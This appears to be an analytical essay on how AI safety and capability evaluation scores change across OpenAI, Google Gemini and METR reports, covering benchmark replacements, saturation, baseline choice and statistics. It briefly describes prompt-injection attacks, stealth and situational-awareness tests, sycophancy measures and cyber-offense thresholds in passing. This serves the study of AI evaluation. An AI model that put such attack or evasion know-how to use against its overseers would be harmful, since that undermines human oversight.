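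Scores on the Production Benchmarks do not measure how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use. For the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), OpenAI also took a sample of real conversations with GPT-5.2 and replayed them with GPT-5.4. It estimated that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4's responses would comply with its harassment policy, before any other safeguards. That figure is closer to what users experience, but it depends on what people were asking GPT-5.2 at the time. A later estimate could differ because usage had changed, even if the models were equally safe.

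### Categories, metrics and chance

Smaller changes also make content test scores harder to compare over time. The Standard evaluation changed slightly between the o3 card in April 2025 and the ChatGPT agent card in July. The o3 card has separate scores for hate and threatening hate, while the ChatGPT agent card has one combined score for hate, no row for harassment and different categories for personal data. In the GPT-5.5 Instant card, OpenAI merged hate with harassment and renamed a category.

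Renaming a test category doesn't affect comparisons if the prompts stay the same. Merging two categories ends both series of scores, and readers can't continue either one without knowing how many prompts came from each. If a model scores 0.90 on hate and 0.70 on harassment, its combined score could be anywhere between those values, depending on the share of prompts from each category.

For Astra, OpenAI replaced the metric "not_unsafe" with a "safe completion rate", which covers the actions a model takes as well as its response. The new metric suits models that send emails and run programs, but it can lower a score even when what the model writes hasn't changed.

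Some categories are too small for precise comparison. In the April card, o4-mini scored 0.93 on extremist propaganda, where o3 scored 1.00. OpenAI noted that the category had only 30 prompts, of which o4-mini refused 28, so each prompt changes the score by more than 0.03. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI considered the decline from GPT-4o to gpt-5-main, the version that answers without long reasoning, statistically significant on threatening hate but not on sexual content involving minors.

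When two models answer the same prompts, statisticians usually compare their pass rates with the McNemar test, which counts only the prompts that one model passed and the other failed. If the models were equally safe, each should pass about half of these. Suppose model A passes 900 of 1,000 prompts and model B passes 880. If their results differed on 40 prompts, A passed 30 of those and B passed 10, and a split that uneven would occur by chance only about 0.2% of the time. If their results differed on 180 prompts, A passed 100 and B passed 80, which would occur by chance about 15% of the time. The scores are the same in both cases, so readers can't run the test without knowing which prompts each model passed.

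### Comparison values that change between cards

In the o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Astra cards, OpenAI notes that comparison values for older models come from the latest versions of those models and may differ from the values at launch. This keeps the comparison within each table fair, because the models probably received the same prompts and were scored by the same grader, and the table shows the older model as users currently find it.

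Taking one score from each card can change the apparent gain between models. SimpleQA is a set of about 4,000 short factual questions that OpenAI uses to measure how often models make things up. In the o3 card, o3 answered 49% correctly. In the August GPT-5 card, o3 answered 54% correctly and gpt-5-thinking 55%, both without web access. The gain from o3 to gpt-5-thinking is therefore one point if both scores come from the GPT-5 card, but six points if o3's score comes from the o3 card.

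The five-point change in o3's score is too large to be chance, since two independent runs on 4,000 questions should differ by no more than about 2 points 95% of the time. OpenAI may have updated the model, the prompt or the grader. Without knowing which, readers cannot tell whether the launch score was too low or the model improved afterwards.

Near the top of a scale, much smaller shifts can change a ranking. StrongReject is a test that combines harmful requests with known jailbreaks. On its sexual-content prompts, ChatGPT agent scored 0.989 and o3 scored 0.987 in July. The August card gave o3 0.991, which is slightly above ChatGPT agent's July score. It is therefore sensible to compare two models only within one table. For a longer series, a reader can add up the differences between models from successive tables, but each difference adds its own error and the test may have changed between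 tables.

OpenAI similarly warns in the Astra card that, because its policies, graders and datasets change, scores from earlier cards are generally not directly comparable with the latest ones unless they appear in the same table. But OpenAI releases models so often that a table with one or two predecessors covers only a few months of progress.

OpenAI has sometimes estimated how much a change to a test affects scores instead of rerunning older models. After correcting faulty grading on a coding test, OpenAI kept earlier models' old scores in the o3 card and estimated that the correction would raise them by 1 to 5 points. For a multilingual performance test, OpenAI printed an older model's scores unadjusted and wrote that a stricter grader would lower them by about 3%. Such estimates take little work and are much more useful than no estimate, but readers have to notice them in the text.

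OpenAI also revises cards after publication. In July 2025 it updated the o3 card with results from a repaired version of SWE-Lancer, a test made of paid freelance programming jobs. In September 2026 it corrected Astra's scores on a health test because of a faulty configuration and removed a comparison chart it considered confusing. It also changed some of Astra's alignment tests, which check whether a model stays within the limits its users set, and added Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. The main part of the card keeps the older results, so readers can use Astra's scores to help compare results across the two versions.

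The replacements can saturate quickly too. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI replaced StrongReject with a harder test in which an attacker adapts over several turns, and also ran GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 on it. For Astra, it dropped two tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email to take control of a model, because recent models had saturated them. OpenAI had noted in March that both tests came from the same data as its training examples, so high scores were little evidence that a model could resist new attacks. On a test introduced with GPT-5.6, the defending model's success rate rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra. The rate reached 99.99% on a companion test, which OpenAI declared saturated one generation after introducing it.

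### The Preparedness tests in four cards

The next table covers the tests OpenAI ran itself and leaves out expert red teaming and work by outside testers. "Added" means that the card is the first of these four to include the test.

| Area and test | o3 (Apr 2025) | ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | GPT-5 (Aug 2025) | GPT-5.4 Thinking (Mar 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology: long-form risk questions | near saturation | kept | kept | dropped |
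| Biology: virology with images | one answer per question | kept | changed to several answers | kept |
| Biology: ProtocolQA, open-ended | best score 43% | kept, o3 score lowered | kept | kept |
| Biology: tacit knowledge | all below 80% | kept | kept | kept, refusals counted two ways |
| Biology: TroubleshootingBench | – | – | added | kept |
| Cyber: capture the flag | 89%, 68% and 59% by level | new set of challenges | kept | professional level only |
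| Cyber: cyber range | 2 scenarios | kept | 5 scenarios | 15 scenarios |
| Cyber: CVE-Bench | – | – | – | added, 34 of 40 challenges |
| Self-improvement: interview coding questions | saturated | dropped | – | – |
| Self-improvement: interview multiple choice | in use | kept | dropped | – |
| Self-improvement: SWE-bench Verified | best score 71% | kept | kept | dropped |
| Self-improvement: OpenAI pull requests | 44% | kept | kept | succeeded by Monorepo-Bench |
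| Self-improvement: SWE-Lancer | in use | absent | in use again | dropped |
| Self-improvement: PaperBench | 18% | cut to 10 papers | kept | dropped |
| Self-improvement: MLE-Bench | – | – | added, best score 9% | kept |
| Self-improvement: OpenAI-Proof Q&A | – | – | added, best score 2% | kept, best score 8.33% |

The two tests that kept the same questions from April 2025 to March 2026 are both in biology. In ProtocolQA, a model must find the error in a laboratory procedure. The tacit-knowledge test covers what people normally learn only by doing the work. OpenAI changed how it obtained the scores on both tests.

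In April, the o3 card reported that a version of o3 with web access and no training to refuse scored 43% on ProtocolQA, just above the median expert's 42%. In a later card, published in July, OpenAI reported a lower score for the same version after excluding more runs or search results that might have given away answers. All the models in the July card, including o3, scored below the median expert.

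On the tacit-knowledge test, no model in the first three cards reached the experts' consensus score of 80%. GPT-5.4 scores above 80% if every refusal counts as correct and below it if none does. Earlier cards list among OpenAI's methods a "helpful-only" version of the model, trained not to refuse. The corresponding passage in the GPT-5.4 card mentions only prompting and scaffolding. Reporting both counts is a reasonable way to handle refusals, but it gives a range, while the older scores for helpful-only models were closer to a direct measurement.

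OpenAI changed its virology test from one correct answer per question to several, on the advice of SecureBio, which supplies the questions. The expert baseline fell from 40% to 22.1%, the same baseline Anthropic uses for its multimodal virology test. Every model scored above the baseline in both formats, so a reader who looks only at that result would not notice the change.

### A new set of hacking challenges

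Capture-the-flag challenges are the clearest case of a replaced test. With twelve attempts per challenge, o3 solved 89% of the high-school challenges, 68% of the collegiate ones and 59% of the professional ones. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI rebuilt the set with more recent challenges and removed trivial ones. It warned that scores could no longer be compared with those in earlier system cards because models scored "roughly 30–50% lower" on the new set.

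That figure is ambiguous. If it means a proportion of the old score, o3's 59% on professional challenges would become 30% to 41%. If it means percentage points, it would become 9% to 29%. OpenAI didn't have to rely on such a conversion, because it also ran o3 and o4-mini on the new set. ChatGPT agent did slightly better than both older models on collegiate challenges and slightly worse on the other two levels. Because all three models took the same test, the results show whether the new model was better at hacking than the last one, which was the question that mattered in July 2025.

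By March 2026, OpenAI was reporting only the professional-level challenges, citing the rise in capabilities. Allowing twelve attempts per challenge had made the easier levels saturate sooner. Also reporting the single-attempt success rate (pass@1) would have left more room to see improvement on those levels.

### A cyber range that grew from two scenarios to fifteen

OpenAI's cyber range tests whether a model can break into a small simulated network and reach a goal such as stealing a file. OpenAI kept the old scenarios when it added new ones, so some results can still be compared across model generations. The range had two scenarios in April 2025 and five by August. In August, gpt-5-thinking solved none of the five without hints in 30 trials each, and the smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini, which did best, solved one, in 2 of 30 trials. In March 2026, OpenAI published results for four newer models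 on fifteen scenarios, including the five from August, and all four models solved all five.

That is a real and rapid improvement. OpenAI had reduced the number of trials from 30 to 16, which makes a success less likely, so that change cannot explain the improvement. Better tools or larger token budgets could explain some of it. Models went from almost no unaided successes on the five scenarios to saturating them within about seven months, so the results show that the models passed this range of difficulty but not how far beyond it they went.

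The overall scores need more care. OpenAI gives the share of scenarios that a model solved at least once.

| Model | Reported score | Score on the 11 scenarios with results for all four models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 47% | 7 of 11, or 64% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 53% | 8 of 11, or 73% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 80% | 10 of 11, or 91% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 73% | 10 of 11, or 91% |

The 47% for GPT-5.2 Thinking corresponds to 7 of 15 scenarios, but four of the 15 have no result for that model, so the score counts missing results as failures. GPT-5.2 Thinking would have matched GPT-5.4's total if it had solved all four, which is unlikely because GPT-5.4 solved only one of them and GPT-5.2-Codex solved none. The apparent decline from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.4 is a difference of one scenario, and it disappears when only the shared scenarios are compared.

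A single scenario is weak evidence. GPT-5.2-Codex solved one called Leaked Token, which both newer models in the table failed. A model with a 5% chance of solving a scenario on each trial will solve it at least once in 16 trials about 56% of the time. ChatGPT agent failed a simple scenario in all 16 trials in July, then succeeded once in 30 trials in August. OpenAI attributed the difference to the larger number of trials.

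### The end of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was for some time the best-known test of whether a model could do a programmer's work. A model receives a real software project and a description of a bug, and hidden tests check its fix. OpenAI used a fixed set of 477 tasks and reported 71% for the best version of o3. It had changed the scaffold, the tools the model works with, a few months earlier with o3-mini, so the difference between o3's score and those of older models was partly due to the new tools.

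The GPT-5 card shows that the score was sensitive to settings. OpenAI announced 74.9% at GPT-5's launch, but the card's result came from a run that allowed longer answers. OpenAI therefore released two official scores for one model at the same time, and a series of scores across models should use only one of them.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using the benchmark to measure coding ability. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that the company had audited 138 of the 500 problems, choosing ones that models often failed. At least 59.4% of those had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, and leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training.

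That is about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If a model scored 75% and failed all 82, the faults would account for about two thirds of its failures. SWE-bench Verified may thus have been near saturation at a score that seemed to leave 25 points for improvement. Training on the problems raises scores, while the faults lower them, so no simple correction can fix the old series of scores.

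The self-improvement tests in the GPT-5.4 card no longer include the benchmark. The nearest remaining test is Monorepo-Bench, in which a model reproduces changes people made to a large internal codebase. It closely resembles OpenAI's earlier test on pull requests, the proposed code changes that programmers send for review. o3 scored 44% on that earlier test. OpenAI gives no way to convert scores between the two tests, and outsiders cannot run either because the code is private.

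OpenAI-Proof Q&A, a self-improvement test, has a continuous but short series of scores. It consists of 20 technical problems that each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day. The best score in August 2025 was 2%, from gpt-5-thinking, and by March 2026 it was 8.33%, from GPT-5.2-Codex. One success in 60 attempts would round to 2% and five would give 8.33%, so this fourfold increase may not be statistically significant. The test is far from saturated, but it is still too hard to measure progress well at such low scores.

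### High and Critical without one continuous series

ChatGPT agent was the first model that OpenAI treated as reaching its High threshold in biology, which covers models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI argued that earlier models had already been on the verge of reaching the threshold and that several small improvements can together move a model past it. It had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could give a novice that kind of help, and the model did no better than its predecessors on the virology test.

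The argument is sensible, and it is better to make a safety decision early than late. But the argument depends on adding up small steps over several releases, which requires stable tests. OpenAI had described the long-form risk questions as near saturation in April, and it changed the format of the virology test a month after ChatGPT agent's release. Outsiders could follow each step within a single system card but had little chance of checking the total change across releases.

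A month later, OpenAI also treated gpt-5-thinking as High, mainly to prepare the organisation for future updates. On TroubleshootingBench, a new test about errors in unpublished laboratory procedures, the model scored one percentage point higher than o3, which OpenAI had placed below High. On the tacit-knowledge test, o3 still had the best score. The change from below High to High between April and August is therefore better evidence of OpenAI's caution than of improvement in the models.

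OpenAI used its cybersecurity tests to rule out High capability. A model has High capability if it removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, for instance by carrying out a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. OpenAI set minimum scores for professional capture-the-flag challenges, the cyber range and CVE-Bench, which consists of flaws in real web applications. GPT-5.4 reached all three. OpenAI stressed that these scores were necessary but not sufficient for High capability, and treated the model as High because it could no longer rule that out. It had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for the same reason shortly before.

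Tests designed to detect a possible High model are of limited use for detecting a Critical one, since a model can pass them all and still be far from the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) said that, based on internal tests from the preceding days and on expert assessments, the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. By the release on 3 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold, meaning that the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

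OpenAI's verdicts rose from below High for GPT-5 to Critical for Astra in about a year. They show the direction of change but are not evenly spaced points on a scale. OpenAI assigned High when it could not rule out a capability, but it assigned Critical in September because it had found one. A trend line through the verdicts would therefore reflect changes in the standard of proof as well as changes in the models.

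### Pro versions and missing measurements

Some gaps arise because OpenAI did not run every test on every model. Its Pro versions use the same underlying model as the Thinking versions but work on a question along several paths at once. OpenAI considered gpt-5-thinking's safety results strong proxies for GPT-5 Pro's and did not repeat the tests, except in biology. It tested GPT-5 Pro separately there because the model was near the High threshold and extra computation can raise scores.

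Critics later complained that GPT-5.2 Pro, and then GPT-5.4 Pro, had been released without their own safety results. The proxy argument is fairly convincing for content tests, because several attempts by the same model are unlikely to change which requests it refuses. It is weaker for dangerous capabilities, where extra attempts can greatly raise the chance of finding a solution. A Pro version gets the full benefit of those attempts only if it can pick out the right answer, which is often possible in hacking but much harder in biology.

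OpenAI's pass@12 results for hacking challenges partly fill this gap because they show what a Thinking model can achieve with many attempts, unlike single-attempt scores such as those on CVE-Bench. The missing results may not have affected safeguards in biology, because OpenAI already treated GPT-5.2 Thinking as High. They could have mattered more in cybersecurity. GPT-5.4 was the first general-purpose model with OpenAI's safeguards for High cyber capability, so OpenAI still placed GPT-5.2 below that threshold, and readers had no cyber score for GPT-5.2 Pro, its strongest version, to check that classification.

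## Google's Gemini safety reports and the choice of comparison model

Google's reports on its Gemini models have gaps like OpenAI's. Even when Google keeps a test, comparing new models with different earlier ones can obscure the trend. In cybersecurity, Google added a harder set of challenges in November 2025 and ran Gemini 3 Pro on both sets. The model solved 11 of the 12 hardest old challenges and none of the 13 new ones, so its results give little basis for comparing scores across the two sets.

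### What Google publishes with each model

Google sets an alert threshold below each of its capability thresholds, which it calls Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), if a model stays below the alert threshold, Google assumes that models it develops before the next round of tests will not reach the CCL. Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page lists four versions of the underlying framework between May 2024 and April 2026.

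Google's safety reports vary widely in detail from model to model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) promised one detailed technical report per model family. Gemini 3 Pro got a separate report on dangerous capabilities. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google published a two-page table of results and referred readers to the Gemini 3 Pro report for details. Gemini 4 Argon, released in October 2026, has a 14-page model card and a 217-page safety report.

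### Key skills, versions 1 and 2

Google's main cyber test is the "key skills" benchmark. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists four skills that the company derived from real attacks: reconnaissance, building tools, using tools and staying hidden. The first version of the benchmark has 50 capture-the-flag challenges, 12 of them hard. Each challenge tests a single bottleneck, such as writing an exploit for a known vulnerability.

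An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash had solved 12 of the 50 challenges but none of the hard ones. Gemini 2.5 models solved 6 of the 12 hard challenges, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. It found an unintended shortcut on two of those 11, but Google's experts judged that it could probably have solved them properly. Without those two, its score would be 9, compared with 6 for Gemini 2.5.

The number of attempts matters more. Google made between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge, depending on the model and the difficulty, and counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. Extra attempts can raise the score even if the model is no better, so the rise from 6 to 11 solved challenges measures progress only if both generations had similar numbers of attempts. Chance is a smaller concern. If Gemini 3 Pro solved everything the 2.5 models had solved, it gained five challenges and lost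 none. If two equally able models differed on five challenges, all five differences would favor the same model only about 6% of the time.

Google expected the first version to become inadequate and developed a second with the same outside partner. The second version's 13 challenges simulate whole attacks, in which a model must, for example, explore a network, break in, map what lies behind and break in again. Introducing the harder version before the old one had completely saturated was good practice. But Gemini 3 Pro scored near the top of the first version and 0 out of 13 on the second. If the new challenges were a random sample of such attacks, this score would be consistent with a true success rate of up to 21%.

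Running the older Gemini 2.5 models on the new challenges would not help much, because they are weaker and would almost certainly also have scored 0. A count of completed stages might have shown a difference between the models, but Google reported only that Gemini 3 Pro solved no challenge from end to end. Google called these results preliminary and hoped to publish more details later.

In February 2026, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro showed an "increase in cyber capabilities" over Gemini 3 Pro, but gave no score on either version of the test. The increase could mean that the model solved the one remaining hard challenge in the old version, or that it completed an attack in the new version, which would be the first score above zero there. It could also reflect better results in additional tests that Google mentions but does not describe.

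Starting with Gemini 3 Pro, Google also retired its other cyber tests because they added little to the key skills results. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the AI Agent Index, a public catalogue of AI agents, lists internal cyber tests from two research papers, published in 2024 and 2025. Google probably retired the older set. Google's reason for retiring the tests is plausible, but outsiders would need Gemini 3 Pro's scores on them to check it.

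Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro all reached the cyber alert threshold but not the Critical Capability Level (CCL). The score on the hard challenges almost doubled from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, so the verdicts alone don't show how much performance changed between models.

### A biology alert that disappeared

In biology and chemistry, Google's assessment of the risk fell while test scores rose. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that spends more computation on each answer, reached the alert threshold for helping people with biological or chemical weapons. Google at first could not rule out that it had also reached the CCL, but later concluded that it had not. Gemini 3 Pro was below the alert threshold, after Google had revised its framework to focus on the additional harm expected in the real world.

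Gemini 3 Pro did significantly better than Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on LAB-Bench, especially on the cloning questions, and about equally well on SecureBio's virology test. Both are knowledge tests, and Google rightly treats them as weak evidence of real danger. Its own experts and outside testers also found that Gemini 3 Pro mainly saved time. But Google DeepMind reports neither Gemini 3 Pro's result under the old rule nor Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's under the new one, so readers can't tell whether the alert disappeared because of the model or because of the new threshold.

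### Comparisons that do not depend on an older Gemini

Two of Google's tests have a baseline outside the Gemini series, so readers can place a new model without knowing which predecessor Google chose.

RE-Bench, a public set of machine-learning research tasks, scores each model against a solution written by a person, which counts as 1. Google leaves out two of the seven tasks because they need internet access. For most of the others, it takes the best of 16 two-hour attempts. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 1.04 and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 1.27. On one task, the newer model cut a program's running time from 300 seconds to 47, while the human solution cut it to 94.

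Some of the 0.23 gain may come from elicitation. Google tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode but does not specify which mode it used for Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 1.04. If Gemini 3 Pro ran without Deep Think, the gain reflects both a better model and more computation.

The manipulation test compares people who talk to a model with people who read flashcards containing common arguments. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google recruited 610 participants and measured how much their beliefs changed and whether they donated to a cause or signed a petition. It found no significant difference between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. Google reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro's highest odds ratio for belief change was 3.6, the same as Gemini 3 Pro's. An odds ratio of 1 would mean that the model worked no better than the flashcards. Using flashcards as the baseline makes it easier to keep comparing new models with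 earlier ones, but two models with the same highest odds ratio can still differ on the other measures.

Google's tests of stealth and situational awareness (a model's ability to work out and use facts about its own setting) have no such reference point. Gemini 3 Pro solved 1 of 4 stealth challenges and 3 of 11 situational awareness challenges. Elsewhere in the same report, Google refers to five stealth challenges and does not explain the difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded almost every time on three situational awareness challenges that no earlier model had solved consistently, but Google does not give a new total.

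### Two candidates for Argon's predecessor

Google's 2026 release schedule made it harder to compare a new flagship model with the previous flagship, the obvious baseline. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page dates Gemini 3.1 Pro to February and the next four main releases, Gemini 3.5 to 3.8 Flash, to between May and September. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) noted that Google had still not released the flagship. Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* reports that Google had planned a Gemini 3.5 Pro but moved on to Gemini 4.

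Argon therefore has two reasonable predecessors to compare it with. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same role but is almost eight months older. Gemini 3.8 Flash is only about six weeks older but belongs to a line that Google has presented as fast and cheap. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) compared the safety results of the 2.5 models with those of their "2.0 and 1.5 counterparts", which suggests comparing Pro with Pro and Flash with Flash.

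The choice of comparison model can reverse a result. In an invented example, a test of flattery finds that the old Pro model gives in to the user 12% of the time, the recent Flash model 6% and the new model 8%. On a test of hidden instructions, attacks succeed against the old Pro model 5% of the time, the Flash model 15% and the new model 10%. A developer who compares the new model with the Pro model on the first test and the Flash model on the second can report that failures fell by a third on both. Every score would be correct, and each comparison would be fair on its own, but against either older model alone, the new model is better on one test and worse on the other.

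For dangerous capabilities, the incentive is instead to choose a strong predecessor, which makes the new model's advance look small. A strong predecessor is also often the right comparison. In the biology tests for Gemini 3 Pro, Google compared the new model with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, its best earlier model, to see whether the new one raised the maximum capability available to an attacker.

### The charge against the Argon report

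The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accuses Google of choosing between Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the baseline "to ensure Argon always wins the comparison". He says the clearest case is sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily, and that there are several others.

His summary of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) supports part of the charge. The report compares Argon with Gemini 3.1 Pro on material that Google's rules forbid, including sexual content involving children. On prompt injection, Google writes that Argon significantly outperforms a different model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, on all tests, but that sentence doesn't explain the change of baseline.

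Changing the comparison model does not by itself establish Google's motive. Gemini 3.8 Flash may have had Google's newest defences against prompt injection, which would have made it the harder model to beat. Google may also have run some tests on only one of the two models. The charge would hold for prompt injection if Gemini 3.1 Pro had resisted the attacks better than Argon, and for forbidden content if Gemini 3.8 Flash had produced less of it than Argon. Confirming the charge for sycophancy requires all three models' scores on the same questions. Until someone compares those scores, the charge remains Mowshowitz's judgement.

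He considers the model's resistance to prompt injection world class and thinks Argon is stronger than Gemini 3.8 Flash in essentially all ways. His broader complaint is that the report often gives scores without enough context to interpret them.

Google DeepMind's older content-safety tables give only the change from the previous model, whereas OpenAI prints re-measured scores for older models. From Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, the changes were all a third of a percentage point or smaller. Without the underlying scores, a reader cannot tell whether a change of 0.33 points removed most of the failures or hardly any. Google also says that the results are not directly comparable with earlier cards because it had improved the tests, so readers cannot add up the changes from card to card. The baseline for the row on the tone of refusals is also uncertain. The table's heading gives it as Gemini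 3.0 Pro, but a footnote, probably left over from an older card, gives it as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### The results against Gemini 3 Pro

The next table uses Gemini 3 Pro as the predecessor throughout because it has the most complete set of published scores. Figures in brackets are differences from Gemini 3 Pro. "Open" marks a cell that cannot be filled from Google's documents for the two Gemini 3 models or from Mowshowitz's summary of Argon's main findings.

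| Test | Gemini 2.5 models | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key skills, version 1, hard challenges | 6 of 12 (−5) | 11 of 12 | open | open |
| Key skills, version 2 | open | 0 of 13 | open | open |
| RE-Bench, average score | chart only | 1.04 | 1.27 (+0.23), Deep Think | open |
| Manipulation, highest odds ratio on belief change | chart only | 3.6 | 3.6 (0) | open |
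| Situational awareness | chart only | 3 of 11 | stronger, no total | open |
| Stealth | chart only | 1 of 4 | similar, no total | open |
| Sycophancy | open | open | open | open |

No row has printed figures for three generations. The cyber figures stop at Gemini 3 Pro, and those for research tasks and manipulation start there, apart from values that can be read off charts. Using the same predecessor throughout prevents selective comparison but cannot replace scores that Google left out.

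For Argon, the summary gives Google's conclusions instead of scores. Google saw a "significant step up" in dangerous capabilities over earlier Gemini models and could not rule out that Argon, without safeguards, was approaching the CCLs for cyberattack and biology. It reached the same conclusion about stealth and situational awareness, which it now assesses against a Tracked Capability Level, a category used alongside the CCLs. It had assessed the same abilities in Gemini 3 Pro against two exploratory CCLs.

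Argon's cyberattack verdict is more serious than Gemini 3.1 Pro's, but it does not show how many of the 13 harder challenges Argon can solve. To add Argon to the cyber series, a reader would need its score on those challenges, the number of attempts, and the missing score for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Without the Gemini 3.1 Pro score, any rise from zero would cover the eleven months since Gemini 3 Pro, and nobody outside Google could tell how much of the rise came before February.

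## METR's time-horizon series: new tasks with old models measured again

In January 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests models from many developers, replaced much of its task set and ran 14 older models on the new tasks. Its series measures each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes at a stated success rate. Rerunning the older models let METR continue the series, but it also showed how much the results depend on the choice of tasks, since progress since 2023 looked about a quarter faster on the new tasks than on the old ones.

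### From timed tasks to a time horizon

METR uses tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can mark. It pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its web page of current time-horizon values. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so two successes of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. For tasks without reliable human times, METR uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

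A model then attempts each task several times. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* lists around eight attempts, while METR's page now lists six. METR uses the share of attempts that succeed, so extra attempts do not inflate the result.

METR next fits a curve to each model's results. In a post on its modelling choices, METR (2026) gives the formula:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

P is the model's chance of success on a task that takes people time t, and h is the model's 50% horizon. The slope, β, is how sharply P falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

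If two models have the same 50% horizon, the one with the shallower curve fails more often on tasks shorter than that horizon and succeeds more often on longer ones. Suppose the 50% horizon is four hours. A model with a slope of 1 has an 80% horizon of one hour and a 20% chance of completing a 16-hour task. A model with a slope of 0.5 has an 80% horizon of only 15 minutes, but a 33% chance of completing the 16-hour task.

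This is the curve from item response theory, but it uses human time instead of a difficulty estimated from models' scores. METR fits the curve to each model separately, so adding a new model does not shift the values of older ones, as it does in Anthropic's index. Human time also gives old and new tasks a common unit. But tasks that take people the same time can differ greatly in difficulty for models. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. Replacing some of those tasks could change GPT-5's horizon considerably, so METR had to run old models again.

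### The move to Time Horizon 1.1

METR (2026) reports that the new version, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, up from 170. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed the definition, the human completion time or both for 53. That leaves 102 tasks unchanged, fewer than half of the new set. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved from its own test software, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed.

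METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models in the old series. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, some needed major changes to their scaffolds, and some had been too far behind the best models of their time to affect the trend. The announcement gives old and new values for seven models. The four-digit numbers identify snapshots of GPT-4.

| Model | Old 50% horizon, minutes | New 50% horizon, minutes | Change |
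|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 0314 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 1106 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Opus 4.5's estimated time horizon rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes on the new task set. Its 95% interval narrowed from 110–1,268 minutes to 170–729 minutes, mainly because the new set has more long tasks.

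The rerun matters most for comparing neighbouring models. Opus 4.5's horizon was 2.1 times GPT-5's on the old version and 1.5 times on the new one. A reader who compared Opus 4.5's new value with GPT-5's old one would get a ratio of 2.3, which is higher than the ratio on either version.

To test how much of the change came from the software, METR ran five models on the old tasks with both Vivaria, the old system, and Inspect, the new one. Moving to Inspect lowered Opus 4.5's time horizon from 289 minutes to 270, so the new tasks account for the rise from 270 to 320. The move also lowered o3's time horizon on the old tasks, from 94 minutes to 78. On the new tasks, o3 scored 116 minutes with Vivaria and 119 with Inspect, so the software had little effect there. Anthropic's last changes to Cybench altered the tasks and the marking at once, and readers were given no similar comparison to separate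 the two effects.

### Doubling times before and after

METR summarises progress as the time in which the horizon of the best models doubles.

| Period | Old version, days | Time Horizon 1.1, days |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 | 197, with old values for models before 2023 |
| Since 2023 | 165 (95% interval 129–211) | 131 (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The agreement in the first row is weaker evidence than it looks, because both trends use the same values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Among models released from 2023 onwards, the new tasks lowered the values for the earlier models and raised them for the recent ones. Opus 4.5's horizon was 54 times that of GPT-4 0314 on the old version and 91 times on the new one.

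METR describes progress since 2023 as 20% faster on the new version. The doubling time is about 20% shorter, so the growth rate is about 26% higher. The horizon grows by a factor of 6.9 per year at the new rate, compared with 4.6 at the old rate.

The new doubling time lies inside the old interval, but METR warns that this isn't very reassuring, because the interval covers the results that an entirely different set of tasks might give, and these two sets share many tasks. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The trends also use somewhat different models, with 17 frontier models in the old series and 11 in the new one. METR publishes its data, so outsiders can recalculate both trends using only the models that appear in both series.

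In both versions, the doubling time since 2024 is about a third shorter than the doubling time since 2023. Both task sets therefore provide evidence that progress sped up, although they give different estimates of its speed.

### The March 2026 correction

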